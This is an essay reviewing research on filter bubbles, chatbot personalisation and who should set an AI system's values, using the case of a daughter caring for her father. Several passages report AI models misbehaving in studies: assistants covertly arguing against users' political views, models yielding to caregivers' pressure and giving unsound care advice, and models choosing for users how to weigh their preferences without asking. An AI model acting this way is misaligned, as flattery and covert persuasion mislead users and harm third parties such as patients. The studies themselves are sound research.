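One of the best social media experiments on whether narrowing changes beliefs is *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), which studied 23,377 American Facebook users around the 2020 presidential election. Politically like-minded sources supplied about half of what a typical user saw. For some participants, the researchers cut this content by about a third for three months. None of the eight planned measures of attitudes, which included dislike of the other party and belief in false claims, changed detectably. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects above roughly 0.12 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

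A related experiment, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), involved about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. Some were shown posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

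In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site with real YouTube videos and recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they made the recommendations either balanced or slanted. Even heavy slanting had no consistent effect on people's policy views, though the exposure was brief.

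Garcia (2023) concluded in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, a commentary on the Facebook and Instagram research, that the research exposes the limits of trying to depolarise people by changing their feeds. This does not show that feeds never polarised anyone. By 2020 people had used ranked feeds for years, and they kept the same friends and followed the same accounts when the ranking changed.

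A later experiment on X supports this caution. PsyPost (2026) reports that the researchers suspected first exposure to an algorithm has a lasting effect. They found that switching on X's algorithm moved users' opinions to the right, and switching it off did not reverse the shift. Feeds can therefore change opinions, but a general shift to the right is not a filter bubble, which would push left-wing users left and right-wing users right.

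### How a chatbot differs from a feed

A feed selects posts that other people wrote and shows them unasked, while a chatbot writes a single answer, usually on request and in private. The single answer could reduce narrowing, because it can sum up both sides for someone who would have clicked on only one. It could also increase narrowing, because readers at least see the opposing posts they scroll past but can't notice an argument that the chatbot left out.

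Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that feeds adapt to each user, while chatbots have mostly learned from all their users together. Any echo chamber a chatbot creates would therefore be shared by all its users. Personalising the chatbot would replace that shared echo chamber with many small ones.

People may also come to trust a chatbot in a way they don't trust a feed. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. How close they felt to it and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. A chatbot that treats everyone alike could therefore gain much of the same influence as one that adapts to each user.

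### Do chatbots infer views and tailor their answers?

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested this on ChatGPT with GPT-4o. They invented a Republican and a Democrat, each with views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. They gave ChatGPT these views, without naming a party, either as standing instructions or through its memory. They then asked eight questions on other subjects and compared the answers with those from an account with no stated views.

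Some answers matched the user's implied politics. Asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT told the Republican with standing instructions to secure the border, support local school choice and set term limits for Congress. It told the Democrat to fund public schools, register voters automatically and invest in clean energy. ChatGPT's choice of news stories and scientific developments showed no such pattern, and its answers about the effects of climate change were nearly the same for everyone.

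The study is small, and chance could explain some of the differences. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu measured how many words pairs of answers shared. The Republican's answers with memory and with standing instructions had an average overlap of 23%, while the Republican's and Democrat's answers had an overlap of 24% or 25%. Word overlap therefore didn't separate the parties, and the evidence of tailoring comes from reading the answers. The test also made inference easy by stating four strong opinions. It was harder to get these opinions into ChatGPT's memory. After 20 messages against diversity programmes, which ChatGPT met with counter-arguments, the researchers had to tell it explicitly to remember the view.

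Training can make a model tailor its answers more. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained small models on preferences labelled with the user's party. Changing the party then changed Mistral-7B's answer to 19–24% of new questions, but Qwen2.5-1.5B's answer to only 3–4%. These figures are rough because the researchers trained each model only once, but they suggest that a developer can't assume its model behaves like another company's.

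A model can reasonably give two people different lists of priorities for America. Tailoring is more worrying when a user's stored opinions shift the model's answers on matters of fact, as they did in tests of memory-induced sycophancy.

### Do people see less variety?

Users may do much of the narrowing themselves. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 Americans to research a controversial subject, such as forgiving student debt, and write a short essay. Some used ordinary web search and others used a chatbot based on GPT-4, but both tools drew on the same balanced collection of documents.

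For each person, the researchers took the share of queries that favoured their existing view and subtracted the share that went against it. The difference averaged 1% for web search and 15–16% for the chatbot. People wrote to the chatbot in fuller sentences, which left more room for opinion. Showing the chatbot's sources made no difference.

This probably overstates the gap between the two tools. Web searchers typed neutral queries but clicked on an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. The chatbot's users had no list of articles to choose from, so more of their preference had to show up in their questions. Their attitudes changed no more than the web searchers' did, and their essays were no more one-sided. But they favoured a new article on their own side over an opposing one by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale of agreement, compared with 0.8 for web searchers.

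In a second experiment, Sharma, Liao and Xiao added chatbots designed to support or oppose the user's view, for a total of 223 participants.

| | Chatbot agreed with the user | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean of queries towards the user's view | 43% | 16% | 12% |
| Lean of essays towards the user's view | 52% | 35% | 16% |
| Shift in attitude towards a more extreme view, on a six-point scale | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

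This is the most direct evidence for a filter bubble, because the agreeing chatbot made people ask more one-sided questions, which would bring still more one-sided answers. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the attitude shift was small and just short of statistical significance. People had searched for only a few minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the shift would grow or fade. The researchers also built the agreeing chatbot to be biased, so a personal assistant would have the same effect only if it tailored its answers about as strongly.

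### Do tailored answers change beliefs?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that knowing about a person made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. A large effect would have made even slight tailoring a concern. In the study, 19 models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. In some conversations the model also had information about the person, such as their initial opinion and reasons, or their age and party. Personalisation moved opinion by a further 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added more than 1 point.

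Telling models to use facts and evidence mattered more, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A single persuasive chatbot with no information about its users may therefore be more dangerous than one that knows them well.

These participants had agreed to discuss politics, which people seldom do with a chatbot in everyday life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's assistant began to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive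 conversation.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects would shift a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Part of the reason is that 40% of the covert group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who met at least one argument on the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the assistant affected only those who met an argument, its effect on them was about

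$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

standard deviations, still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many arguments but did not change their minds more. The covert remarks were also brief, at a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

Velez and colleagues tested arguments against people's views, while a filter bubble reinforces those views. Their result makes it less likely that passing remarks in everyday conversations change opinions much, but reinforcement may differ in two ways. People may accept agreeable arguments more readily, and they may become more certain without changing position, which a survey of positions would miss. In the earlier experiments, people who talked to flattering chatbots did become more certain, though about personal quarrels rather than politics.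 Users in the Velez study also noticed the covert persuasion. They rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot agreed with everyone would probably avoid that reaction.

Tailoring can also bring people closer to the truth. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, asked 1,265 people to rate true and false political statements around the 2024 American election. Each participant then saw three responses, either all from other people or two from people and one from a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot which statements were true and had it adapt its sources and style to the reader. On a five-point scale, people who saw the chatbot's response moved 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.10 for the others.

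The chatbot also led people to follow more accurate accounts, whereas an echo chamber would have reinforced their errors. Even leaving out the most accurate account each person followed, the others were 1.55 points from the truth on average, compared with 2.02 in the group without a chatbot. But no group saw an accurate chatbot without personalisation, so the experiment can't show that adapting to the reader helped. The small effect of personalisation in Hackenburg and colleagues' study suggests that the facts accounted for most of the benefit. The experiment does show that a system can adapt to someone's style without adapting the facts to their beliefs.

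### When users sort themselves among AI systems

A filter bubble could also form even if no chatbot adapted to individuals. If Democrats and Republicans chose different systems, and each company trained its system on its own users' feedback, the systems would diverge. Törnberg and colleagues call this a "centrifugal alignment spiral". A political community would then become the unit of alignment through users' choices in the market, without anyone having decided that it should.

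Their argument combines evidence from real people with evidence from invented ones.

| Question | Where the evidence comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do Democrats and Republicans choose different AI systems? | An earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans | Their choices differed by 10 percentage points at first, and by 20 in a later task that paid for accuracy |
| Do people stay with a system? | The same experiment | 71% returned to a model they had preferred before |
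| Does partisan feedback change a model? | Invented users whose preferences came from Pew surveys | Pairs of models gave different answers to 12–41% of new questions |
| Do the differences grow? | A simulation of 5,000 users and four AI systems | They grew under some assumptions but not others |

To test the effect of feedback, the researchers trained two copies of the same model, one for a 90% Democratic audience and one for a 90% Republican audience. Real audiences are much less sorted by party. A 20-point gap could mean that 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans choose one of two systems. If the parties were equal in size, that system's audience would be only 60% Democratic. Each simulated Democrat also preferred the available answer most popular among Democrats, which removed all disagreement within the party. The new questions were the ones on which the parties differed most.

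Some of the differences between paired models were probably random, and the researchers didn't train two copies on the same feedback to measure how much. But in all five runs for each of the three models, the copy with the Democratic audience gave more Democratic answers on average. The direction of the effect is therefore convincing, though we can learn little about commercial chatbots from its size.

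The simulation depends on how strongly users respond to a system's politics, a number called $\alpha$. If $d$ is half the difference between two systems' political distances from a user, the gap $g$ between the parties' choices is roughly

$$g = \tanh(\alpha d), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = \frac{\operatorname{atanh}(g)}{d}$$

The observed gap of 10 points gives an $\alpha$ of about 1 if $d$ is 0.10, but about 2 if $d$ is 0.05. Nobody has measured $d$, so we can't tell whether users respond weakly to large political differences or strongly to small ones. The plausible values fall on both sides of the point where the spiral begins. Nobody has shown that users would notice the differences that partisan feedback creates and switch systems because of them, either. Törnberg and colleagues accept that they have identified a possible mechanism rather than a trend.

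### The risk of one voice for everyone

A single pooled model avoids this kind of division but may make people's opinions too similar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 could use GPT-4o mini, and about half of those used it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users than among people without the model. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less like their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

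The researchers chose at random who had access to the model, but not who used it heavily. People with weak opinions may have been more willing to let it write for them. A second test avoids this problem by using 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students revised their own drafts in many different directions, but models from three companies all pushed the same drafts in a similar direction, even when told only to correct the grammar. One student had concluded that the drawbacks might still outweigh the benefits, and a model turned this into an argument for waiting until society could "truly reap" the advantages.

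This shows that models can change what people appear to think, but not that the writers changed their minds. A change in apparent opinion can still affect decisions. At a major machine learning conference, an automated detector classified 21% of peer reviews as AI-generated. These reviews gave scores a point higher on average and paid less attention to the clarity and significance of the research.

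Qiu and colleagues describe how opinions could become both uniform and wrong. People tell an AI system what they believe, developers train it on what users say, and it repeats those beliefs to them. Users then treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly reflects their own earlier opinions. They become more confident, and the system learns from that confidence.

In their mathematical version, one AI system and $N-1$ users try to estimate some quantity from noisy observations. The system gives each user's stated belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the system's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group is certain not to settle on the truth if

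$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left side measures how much a belief grows as it passes from the users to the system and back. With 100 users, it exceeds 1 if both weights are just above 0.1. With a separate system for each user, $N-1$ is 1, so either the user or the system would have to trust the other more than itself. For a given level of trust, the condition for lock-in is therefore harder to meet with personal systems than with a pooled one. But a personal assistant would probably give its only user far more weight than a shared model gives any one of millions. Qiu and colleagues stress that lock-in can occur with any number of users.

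Real users may also check facts elsewhere, and models can learn from sources other than their users' opinions. The evidence from actual use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations with OpenAI's models over a year and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. It turned downwards after three model updates, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the most active individuals, however, only two of six measures fell significantly. Changes in what people used the models for could explain some of these results.

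### Would requiring variety help?

A regulator or developer could require systems to present a range of views. This would address narrowing directly, but Sharma, Liao and Xiao found that a chatbot that disagreed with people barely made their questions less one-sided. Their essays did become more balanced, which suggests that they took in the opposing arguments without looking for more. Who seems to be speaking may also matter. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that chatbots could reduce polarisation by challenging what people expected of partisans.

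A milder requirement would stop a system from exaggerating a user's leanings. News sites can do this through calibration, which keeps recommendations in proportion to a person's past reading. If 70% of the articles someone has read are left-wing, about 70% of their recommendations would be too, rather than the 100% that might bring the most clicks. In simulations based on 40,000 articles, *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) found that calibration slowed polarisation but did not stop it.

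Keeping whole systems from drifting apart requires a different remedy, such as pooling feedback from their audiences. In a small test, Törnberg and colleagues found that models trained on separate partisan audiences gave different answers to 32% of questions. When both models learned from pooled feedback, this fell to 4%. But pooling gives everyone a more similar system, which makes homogenisation and lock-in more likely. It would also require rival companies to share data or standards, and someone would have to decide whose feedback counts. Filter bubbles come from differences between users' answers and homogenisation comes from a lack of them, so no single rule about variety can reduce both risks.

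A developer could instead give everyone the same evidence and main arguments and leave the conclusions to users. Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who used the model mainly for information or advice wrote essays about as varied as those of people without it. This is only suggestive, because they had chosen to use it that way. When the daughter asks about care homes, the assistant would give her the strongest arguments on both sides whatever her politics, perhaps in the brief style she prefers, and let her write her own letter to her representative. It would not treat settled facts as open to debate, since presenting a false claim about vaccines as one more point of view would spread the error.

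Outsiders could check whether a company kept to this. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors ask a chatbot the same questions over time and compare its answers. For a personal assistant, auditors would also have to ask those questions from accounts with different political histories.

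## Is there a principled rule for choosing the unit?

An auditor can check that an assistant gives everyone the same facts and varies only the rest, but someone must first decide what should be the same for everyone. Writers on AI, democracy and public finance have proposed several rules for this.

### Let everyone affected count

The all-affected principle comes from democratic theory. In the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1970 version, everyone affected by a government's decisions has a right to take part in that government. Miller (2020) also quotes a broader version in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, in which people "relevantly affected" by any decision should have some influence over it. If the principle were applied to a chatbot, the unit for each answer would be everyone whose life the answer might change. In the case of the daughter's month away, that would include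 her father.

The outcome depends on how much influence each person gets. *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* distinguishes an equal say for everyone affected from a say in proportion to what each has at stake. With an equal say, if the father and the brother both want the daughter to stay, she loses by two to one. With a proportional say, if the father's stake is 10, hers is 6 and her brother's is 1, she loses by 11 to 6. But if she is close to collapse and her stake is really 12, she wins by 12 to 11, so it matters a great deal who measures the stakes.

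Marriage is a hard case for the principle. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, repeats the philosopher Robert Nozick's point that rejected suitors are deeply affected by someone's choice of spouse but have no right to a say in it. If a woman asks a chatbot to help her write a letter turning down a proposal, the suitor's values shouldn't determine what the letter says. Miller gives the example of job applicants, who have a lot at stake but don't belong on the selection committee. Defenders reply that the principle applies only where it doesn't conflict with individual rights. That is sensible, but it means that who gets a say depends largely on which rights are recognized.

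Valentini separates who should decide from how they should decide, and argues that people's interests matter mainly to the second question. For example, someone choosing a spouse should be sensitive to the suitors' feelings. On this view, the father can expect his daughter's assistant to take his welfare seriously, but not to adopt his opinion.

The principle can also cover far too many people. A chatbot's advice about care homes might affect nurses, taxpayers and families waiting for a bed. The political philosopher Robert Goodin accepts a very broad reading of the principle. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this reading is the only coherent one, but that it leaves the principle unable to draw boundaries. The unit for almost every question would then be humanity.

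Its main rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to the people a decision binds. Miller finds this more convincing, because having a say gives people some protection against those with power over them. If the daughter has the authority to place her father in the home, he gets a say, but her brother, who is only affected, does not.

Neither principle helps a father with advanced dementia, because he can't take part. Saunders (2012), in *Defining the demos*, points out that not everyone with interests is an agent who can vote. He would restrict how a group may treat outsiders rather than enlarge the group. Such restrictions can also protect infants and animals.

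### When the user is not the person affected

Any of these principles requires a chatbot to notice who has something at stake. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues tested this in October 2026 in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, using 450 cases drawn from clinical guidelines and reference works, 150 each about older people, children and animals. One model played the caregiver and another the doctor or vet. In some conversations the caregiver stated no preference, and in others the caregiver kept asking for a course of action that the guidelines rated as worse. The researchers counted how often a model gave inappropriate advice within five exchanges, using only cases where its first answer to a neutral question was sound.

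| Model | No stated preference | Caregiver wants the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Appeals to practical difficulty were especially effective. When the caregiver also stressed what was realistically manageable, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose to 65.2%.

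In 112 of the cases about older people, the researchers had either the patient or the patient's adult child make the same request. Compared with neutral conversations, bad advice rose by 35.4 percentage points when the patient asked and by 33.4 when the child did. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −8.3 to 4.5 points, so there is little evidence that the models treated the two differently.

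The models arguably should have treated a caregiver's preference differently from a patient's own. Under Mill's harm principle, a competent patient may refuse treatment for his own reasons, but this gives his daughter no right to refuse it for him. Under the American Medical Association's guidance, people who decide for a patient should follow the patient's known wishes or best interests. Yet when the caregiver wanted the worse option, only 12.6% of the models' first bad answers included a question about the patient's wishes or a suggestion to check them. Where the advice stayed sound throughout, 17.5% of final answers included one.

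The true effect is probably smaller than the table suggests. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 conversations. In their ratings of a matched subset, the caregiver's preference raised the failure rate by 17 and 20 points, compared with 47 points in the automatic judge's ratings. The simulated caregivers also never gave up, whereas many real ones would.

Adding an instruction to put the patient's care first helped somewhat. In the cases about children whose caregivers wanted the worse option and pressed for it in various ways, the instruction cut Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 56.7% to 42.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 40.1% to 32.4%.

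The medical guidance suggests that decisions about the father's medicines and daily care should be based on his wishes and interests, even though his daughter is the one typing. It doesn't cover how much of her own life she owes him.

### Decide at the lowest level that works

Subsidiarity is the principle that a decision belongs to the smallest unit able to make it well. Conwill, Levis Scheirer and Scheirer (2026), in *Do We Need Subsidiarity in Software?*, describe this as the "lowest level possible and the highest level necessary". Control stays at the lower level by default, and anyone who wants to move it up has to justify the move. The idea developed largely in Catholic social teaching, in response to the concentration of economic power during the Industrial Revolution, and is now a general principle of European Union law. Unlike libertarianism, it accepts that higher levels must sometimes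 step in.

Conwill and colleagues applied the principle to data collection, with the user as the lowest level, then the community, then the platform. The people they interviewed mostly wanted to control their own data, but were more willing to leave control to the platform for browsers, search engines and social media. They wanted the most privacy in chat applications. Even one person may therefore want decisions made at different levels for different matters, though wanting a company to handle one's search history is very different from wanting it to supply one's values.

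The difficulty lies in the words "able to take it well". If the father loses weight during the month, the household may have decided badly or been unlucky. A developer would need a standard for good decisions before it could say which units can make them.

A very capable system makes this problem worse. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) draws on the philosopher Andreas Føllesdal to separate two reasons for keeping decisions local. Local bodies can often decide effectively, and people have an interest in governing themselves. Rost considers a superintelligent authority that outperforms every human institution. In that case, effectiveness would always favor moving decisions upward, and only the interest in self-government would favor keeping them local.

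A milder version could arise with the daughter's assistant if it predicted more accurately than she does whether she will regret going. If effectiveness were all that mattered, the assistant should decide. Subsidiarity leaves the decision with her only if running her own life has value even when she does it less well, and measuring the assistant's accuracy cannot settle whether it does.

The principle's most useful feature is that it puts the burden of proof on a developer that wants to impose a single answer on everyone. The developer has to show what goes wrong if answers vary, which is easy when someone asks for help starting a pandemic but hard when someone asks how often to visit a parent.

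### Personalise what affects only the user

Gârbacea proposes a more specific test. Systems may adapt their behaviour to a user when the effects fall mainly on that user, but should treat everyone alike when the effects reach other people.

| Treatment | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Personalise freely | Tone, length, format, level of expertise | Mainly affects the user |
| Personalise with safeguards | Value-laden subjects, emotional situations, vulnerable users | May reinforce harmful patterns |
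| Keep the same for everyone | Facts, safety-critical information, content that harms third parties | Affects other people |

The example of Cahyono's petrol generator shows how the test could work. Brevity belongs in the first row and a warning about carbon monoxide belongs in the third, so a developer has to sort the parts of an answer before applying a user's length setting.

However, the third row doesn't quite follow from the test. Gârbacea also uses it for content that could harm the user, and someone who believes a false claim about their own diet may hurt nobody else. The good reasons to give that person accurate information concern their own good. The framework therefore combines a rule about harm to others with some protection of users from themselves.

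The daughter's month away fits two rows because it is a value-laden subject and it affects her father. Most moral questions affect somebody else, so if any such effect required a common answer, users could personalise little beyond style. If only violations of people's rights required one, she could decide for herself whether to take the month but could not leave her father without care. Gârbacea would have people set the boundaries through "transparent deliberation" and processes that allow challenges, much as legal systems make rules for people who disagree, but this proposal leaves open who should deliberate.

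### Narrow the scope until few conflicts remain

Varshney and colleagues would instead look for a reflective equilibrium, which people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. In the process, they would narrow a system's scope until it contained few conflicts of value. This works well for a chatbot that answers questions about one company's travel policy, because it doesn't need to settle what humanity as a whole thinks.

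For moral questions, the unit chosen depends on how much conflict a developer will tolerate. In the earlier example of a hundred people, 50% disagree with any single answer for everyone. Within each country, 30% disagree with the majority, and within the four communities the figures are 5%, 47%, 20% and 30%. A developer that accepts up to 35% would stop at the nation. One that accepts up to 25% would stop at the community for 60 people and go on to individuals for the other 40. For someone who wants to leave every evening and stay every morning, the unit could shrink further, to the moment.

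A more serious problem is that the developer can remove a conflict by leaving out the person who objects. The daughter and her father disagree about the month, so a scope that includes only the daughter looks better. A town that unanimously wants to dump its waste in a river also passes the test.

Varshney and colleagues give a reason to resist this. They complain that alignment focuses too much on the person who acts and too little on the person acted on, and they recommend the "platinum rule" of treating others as they would like to be treated. A developer could apply the rule by including everyone an answer affects before narrowing the group, but the daughter and her father would still disagree.

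### What separate standards gain and cost

The economist Wallace Oates analysed a similar choice for governments. His decentralisation theorem of 1972 compares one uniform level of a public service with a separate level for each community. If central provision saves no money and no community's choice affects another, separate levels serve people at least as well as a uniform one, and better if communities want different levels.

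To adapt this, suppose a chatbot's advice to carers can range from 0, which puts the carer first, to 10, which puts the parent first. One community's ideal is 2 and another's is 8. If each community's loss is the square of its distance from its ideal, the best uniform policy is 5, and the total loss is

$$(5-2)^2 + (5-8)^2 = 18$$

Separate policies eliminate this loss, so they are better only if they cause less than 18 more in spillovers than the uniform policy does.

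The threshold depends on how far apart the communities are. With ideals of 4 and 6, a uniform policy loses only 2, so even small spillovers would justify it. For $N$ communities of equal size, separate policies are better when

$$N\sigma^2_{\text{between}} \;>\; S + E$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between the communities' ideals, $S$ is the extra spillover and $E$ is the extra error from estimating each ideal with less data. Partial pooling reduces $E$. If both $S$ and $E$ are zero, smaller units always do at least as well, as in the example of a hundred people.

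A developer can also let communities' policies differ within limits, which can be better than either a uniform policy or fully separate ones. Suppose contradictory advice causes quarrels in families that span both communities, and the harm from quarrels is half the squared difference between the two policies. Fully separate policies then cause 18 units of harm through quarrels, as much as the uniform policy causes through poor fit. Policies of 3.5 and 6.5 cause 4.5 units through poor fit and 4.5 through quarrels, for a total of 9.

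The theorem gives less guidance on who should be in control. In *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, Besley and Coate consider a central government that can give each district a different level of service. If governments are benevolent, the usual disadvantages of centralisation disappear, so any case for decentralisation must come from politics. Similarly, an AI company can already easily give different answers to different communities. It has reason to do so if those answers suit each community better, but the case for communities controlling the system needs a further reason, such as doubt that the company will act in their interests.

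The theorem also assumes that each unit can have its own policy. Two communities can get different advice, but the daughter and her father can't have separate outcomes, because she either goes or doesn't. We can use the calculation to compare rules for many households, but not to resolve a disagreement inside one.

Developers could measure many of the formula's inputs. Surveys can estimate people's ideals, and tests on new answers can estimate the error. A trial could even record whether parents had more falls or hospital admissions when their carers used a particular chatbot.

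Other inputs require a value judgment. Someone has to compare a father's unhappy month with a daughter's exhaustion, and decide whether one community's dismay at how another treats its parents counts as a spillover. If it does, almost any difference between communities could justify a uniform rule. Squaring the distances is also a value judgment, because it makes one community that is 3 points from its ideal count as much as nine that are 1 point away. If loss were simply distance, every uniform policy from 2 to 8 would produce the same total loss of 6, and the calculation would give no reason to prefer the middle.

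### Different units for different matters

Kirk and colleagues put the idea of variation within limits into practice with three tiers:

- Public limits: the company that supplies the model must block content that is very likely to be illegal nationally or internationally, such as terrorist material and threats of violence.
- Provider rules: that company, or a business building on its model, may add restrictions and requirements, such as presenting several views on whether cannabis should be legal.
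- User choice: users decide how they want the system to respond within the other two tiers.

A lower tier can't override a higher one. A model should usually refuse a request that breaks a public limit, but if a request breaks a provider's rule, the model might give a warning or offer support instead.

A tiered rule, which assigns different matters to different units, is more promising than a search for one unit. Nations, or groups of nations, set the outer limits, and individuals decide what is left. The middle tier is harder to classify. A church or union that runs its own chatbot could use it to apply a community's standards, but a commercial provider would apply its own. Humanity as a whole has a role only through international law.

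Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond existing law, they supply no principle for deciding what belongs in each tier of the framework. They suggest that a chatbot might express different political views "within the limits of liberal democratic values", which would exclude fascism. Many people would agree with that limit, but some users would reject it, and not all countries' laws contain it.

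Whoever draws the boundaries has a lot of power, because a restriction set by the maker of a popular model applies to every business that builds on it. The tiers also depend on companies acting in good faith or under effective regulation, and anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an openly available model without the tiers.

### Who chooses the unit?

Drawing the boundaries by vote requires first deciding who may vote. In country B of the hundred-person example, most people think carers should put their parents first, but 7 of the 10 people in one community disagree. If those ten vote on whether to have their own standard, they choose it by 7 to 3. If the whole country votes, and everyone wants their own view to apply as widely as possible, it rejects a separate standard by 35 to 15. If all one hundred people vote, they tie. Holding another vote to decide who should take part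 would raise the same question.

Political theorists call the problem of choosing the unit the boundary problem. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, notes that every idea of democracy refers to a "people" but that classic works paid little attention to who belongs to it. Some philosophers conclude that the problem has no solution. They either accept existing states, reasoning that new borders would be just as arbitrary, or want those left out to remain able to challenge borders. Miller finds neither response satisfactory, because new borders have sometimes allowed democracy to work better, but democracy also needs a fairly stable group of people who can make consistent decisions over time.

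Miller suggests considering together where a decision applies, who takes part in it and which issues the group may decide. Oxford's council decides about rubbish collection in the city but not about health services. Similarly, a carers' forum might set the rules for advice on its own site but not for its members' personal assistants. If a unit seems wrong, a developer can change what it decides as well as who belongs to it.

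Miller favours units in which members have roughly equal influence over time and enough solidarity to accept decisions they dislike. These conditions favour lasting groups that decide many issues, because people who lose one vote can hope to win others. They often favour existing states. Song likewise argues in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* that the group that decides should be bounded by the state. A panel that a company surveys once doesn't meet Miller's conditions, and neither do a chatbot's users, most of whom never meet or decide anything together.

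Valentini doubts that any general principle settles who should decide, and thinks the answer depends on the purpose of the activity, the values at stake and what is feasible. In 2016 Valentini was an Italian citizen living in Britain. Having no vote in that year's referendum on leaving the European Union troubled Valentini more than having none in the American presidential election, although the election arguably affected more of Valentini's interests. Britain could easily have included long-term residents from other member states, many of whom had moved there on terms that the referendum put at risk. A similar complaint might be fair if a company let people shape an assistant to their own values for two years and then replaced those values with its own.

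Because of the regress, people can't approve every step by a vote, but some choices of unit can still be better than others. Miller observes that rules can be legitimate without a democratic origin, as when states negotiate international regulation. A developer can therefore start with a provisional division, publish its reasons and let people, including those who don't use the system, challenge the division. The developer has to make the first choice itself unless a government or another body does.

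### A choice that models make unasked

Choosing a unit of two or more people does not settle how to combine their preferences. Du (2026) found in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* that models usually decide this without asking. Three models received two users' ratings of five options and had to help them choose one. In 1,200 cases, half with invented ratings and half with real film ratings, two common rules gave different results. One rule picks the option with the highest total rating, and the other picks the option whose lowest rating is highest.

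In one of Du's cases, one user rated the first option 1 and the other rated it 9, while both rated the second option 4. The first option has the higher total, by 10 to 8, and the second has the higher minimum, by 4 to 1. The first could be a month away that delights the daughter and makes her father miserable, and the second could be a week away that both find tolerable.

| Who was to decide how to combine the ratings | Cases in which the model chose an option |
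|---|---|
| Nobody specified | 93–98% |
| The users kept the decision | 0–0.1% |
| The users left it to the model | 100% |

When users kept the decision, the models almost always explained what each approach would lead to and asked the users which they wanted. But when both users had the same favourite, the models made a recommendation in 83–100% of cases.

When users left the decision to the models, Qwen 3.6 Plus chose the film option with the highest total rating 86% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 58% and Claude Sonnet 5 41%. Each could apply both rules perfectly when told to, so ability doesn't explain the difference. With no rule specified, repeating the same request also changed the choice in 8–20% of cases.

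Real families rarely state their preferences as numbers, and they can argue back. Still, the study suggests that how a father's month goes could depend on which company's model his daughter uses, or partly on chance. Telling the model to ask before it weighs one person against another seems to prevent this, at least in simple cases.

### The carer's question under each rule

The table applies each rule to the daughter's question and shows what it offers her father.

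| Rule | Whose judgment settles the month | What the father gets |
|---|---|---|
| All-affected principle | Hers, her father's and perhaps her brother's | A say, though the others could outvote him |
| Subsidiarity | Hers, or the household's | Help from a higher level if the household can't protect him |
| Personalise what affects only the user | Hers, with safeguards, unless the harm to him is serious | Common rules against harming him |
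| Narrow until few conflicts remain | Hers alone | Nothing, if the scope leaves him out |
| Oates's theorem, adapted | Each household's, unless spillovers are too large | A weight in the total loss |
| Three tiers | Hers, within the law and the provider's rules | Whatever protection the law and the provider give him |

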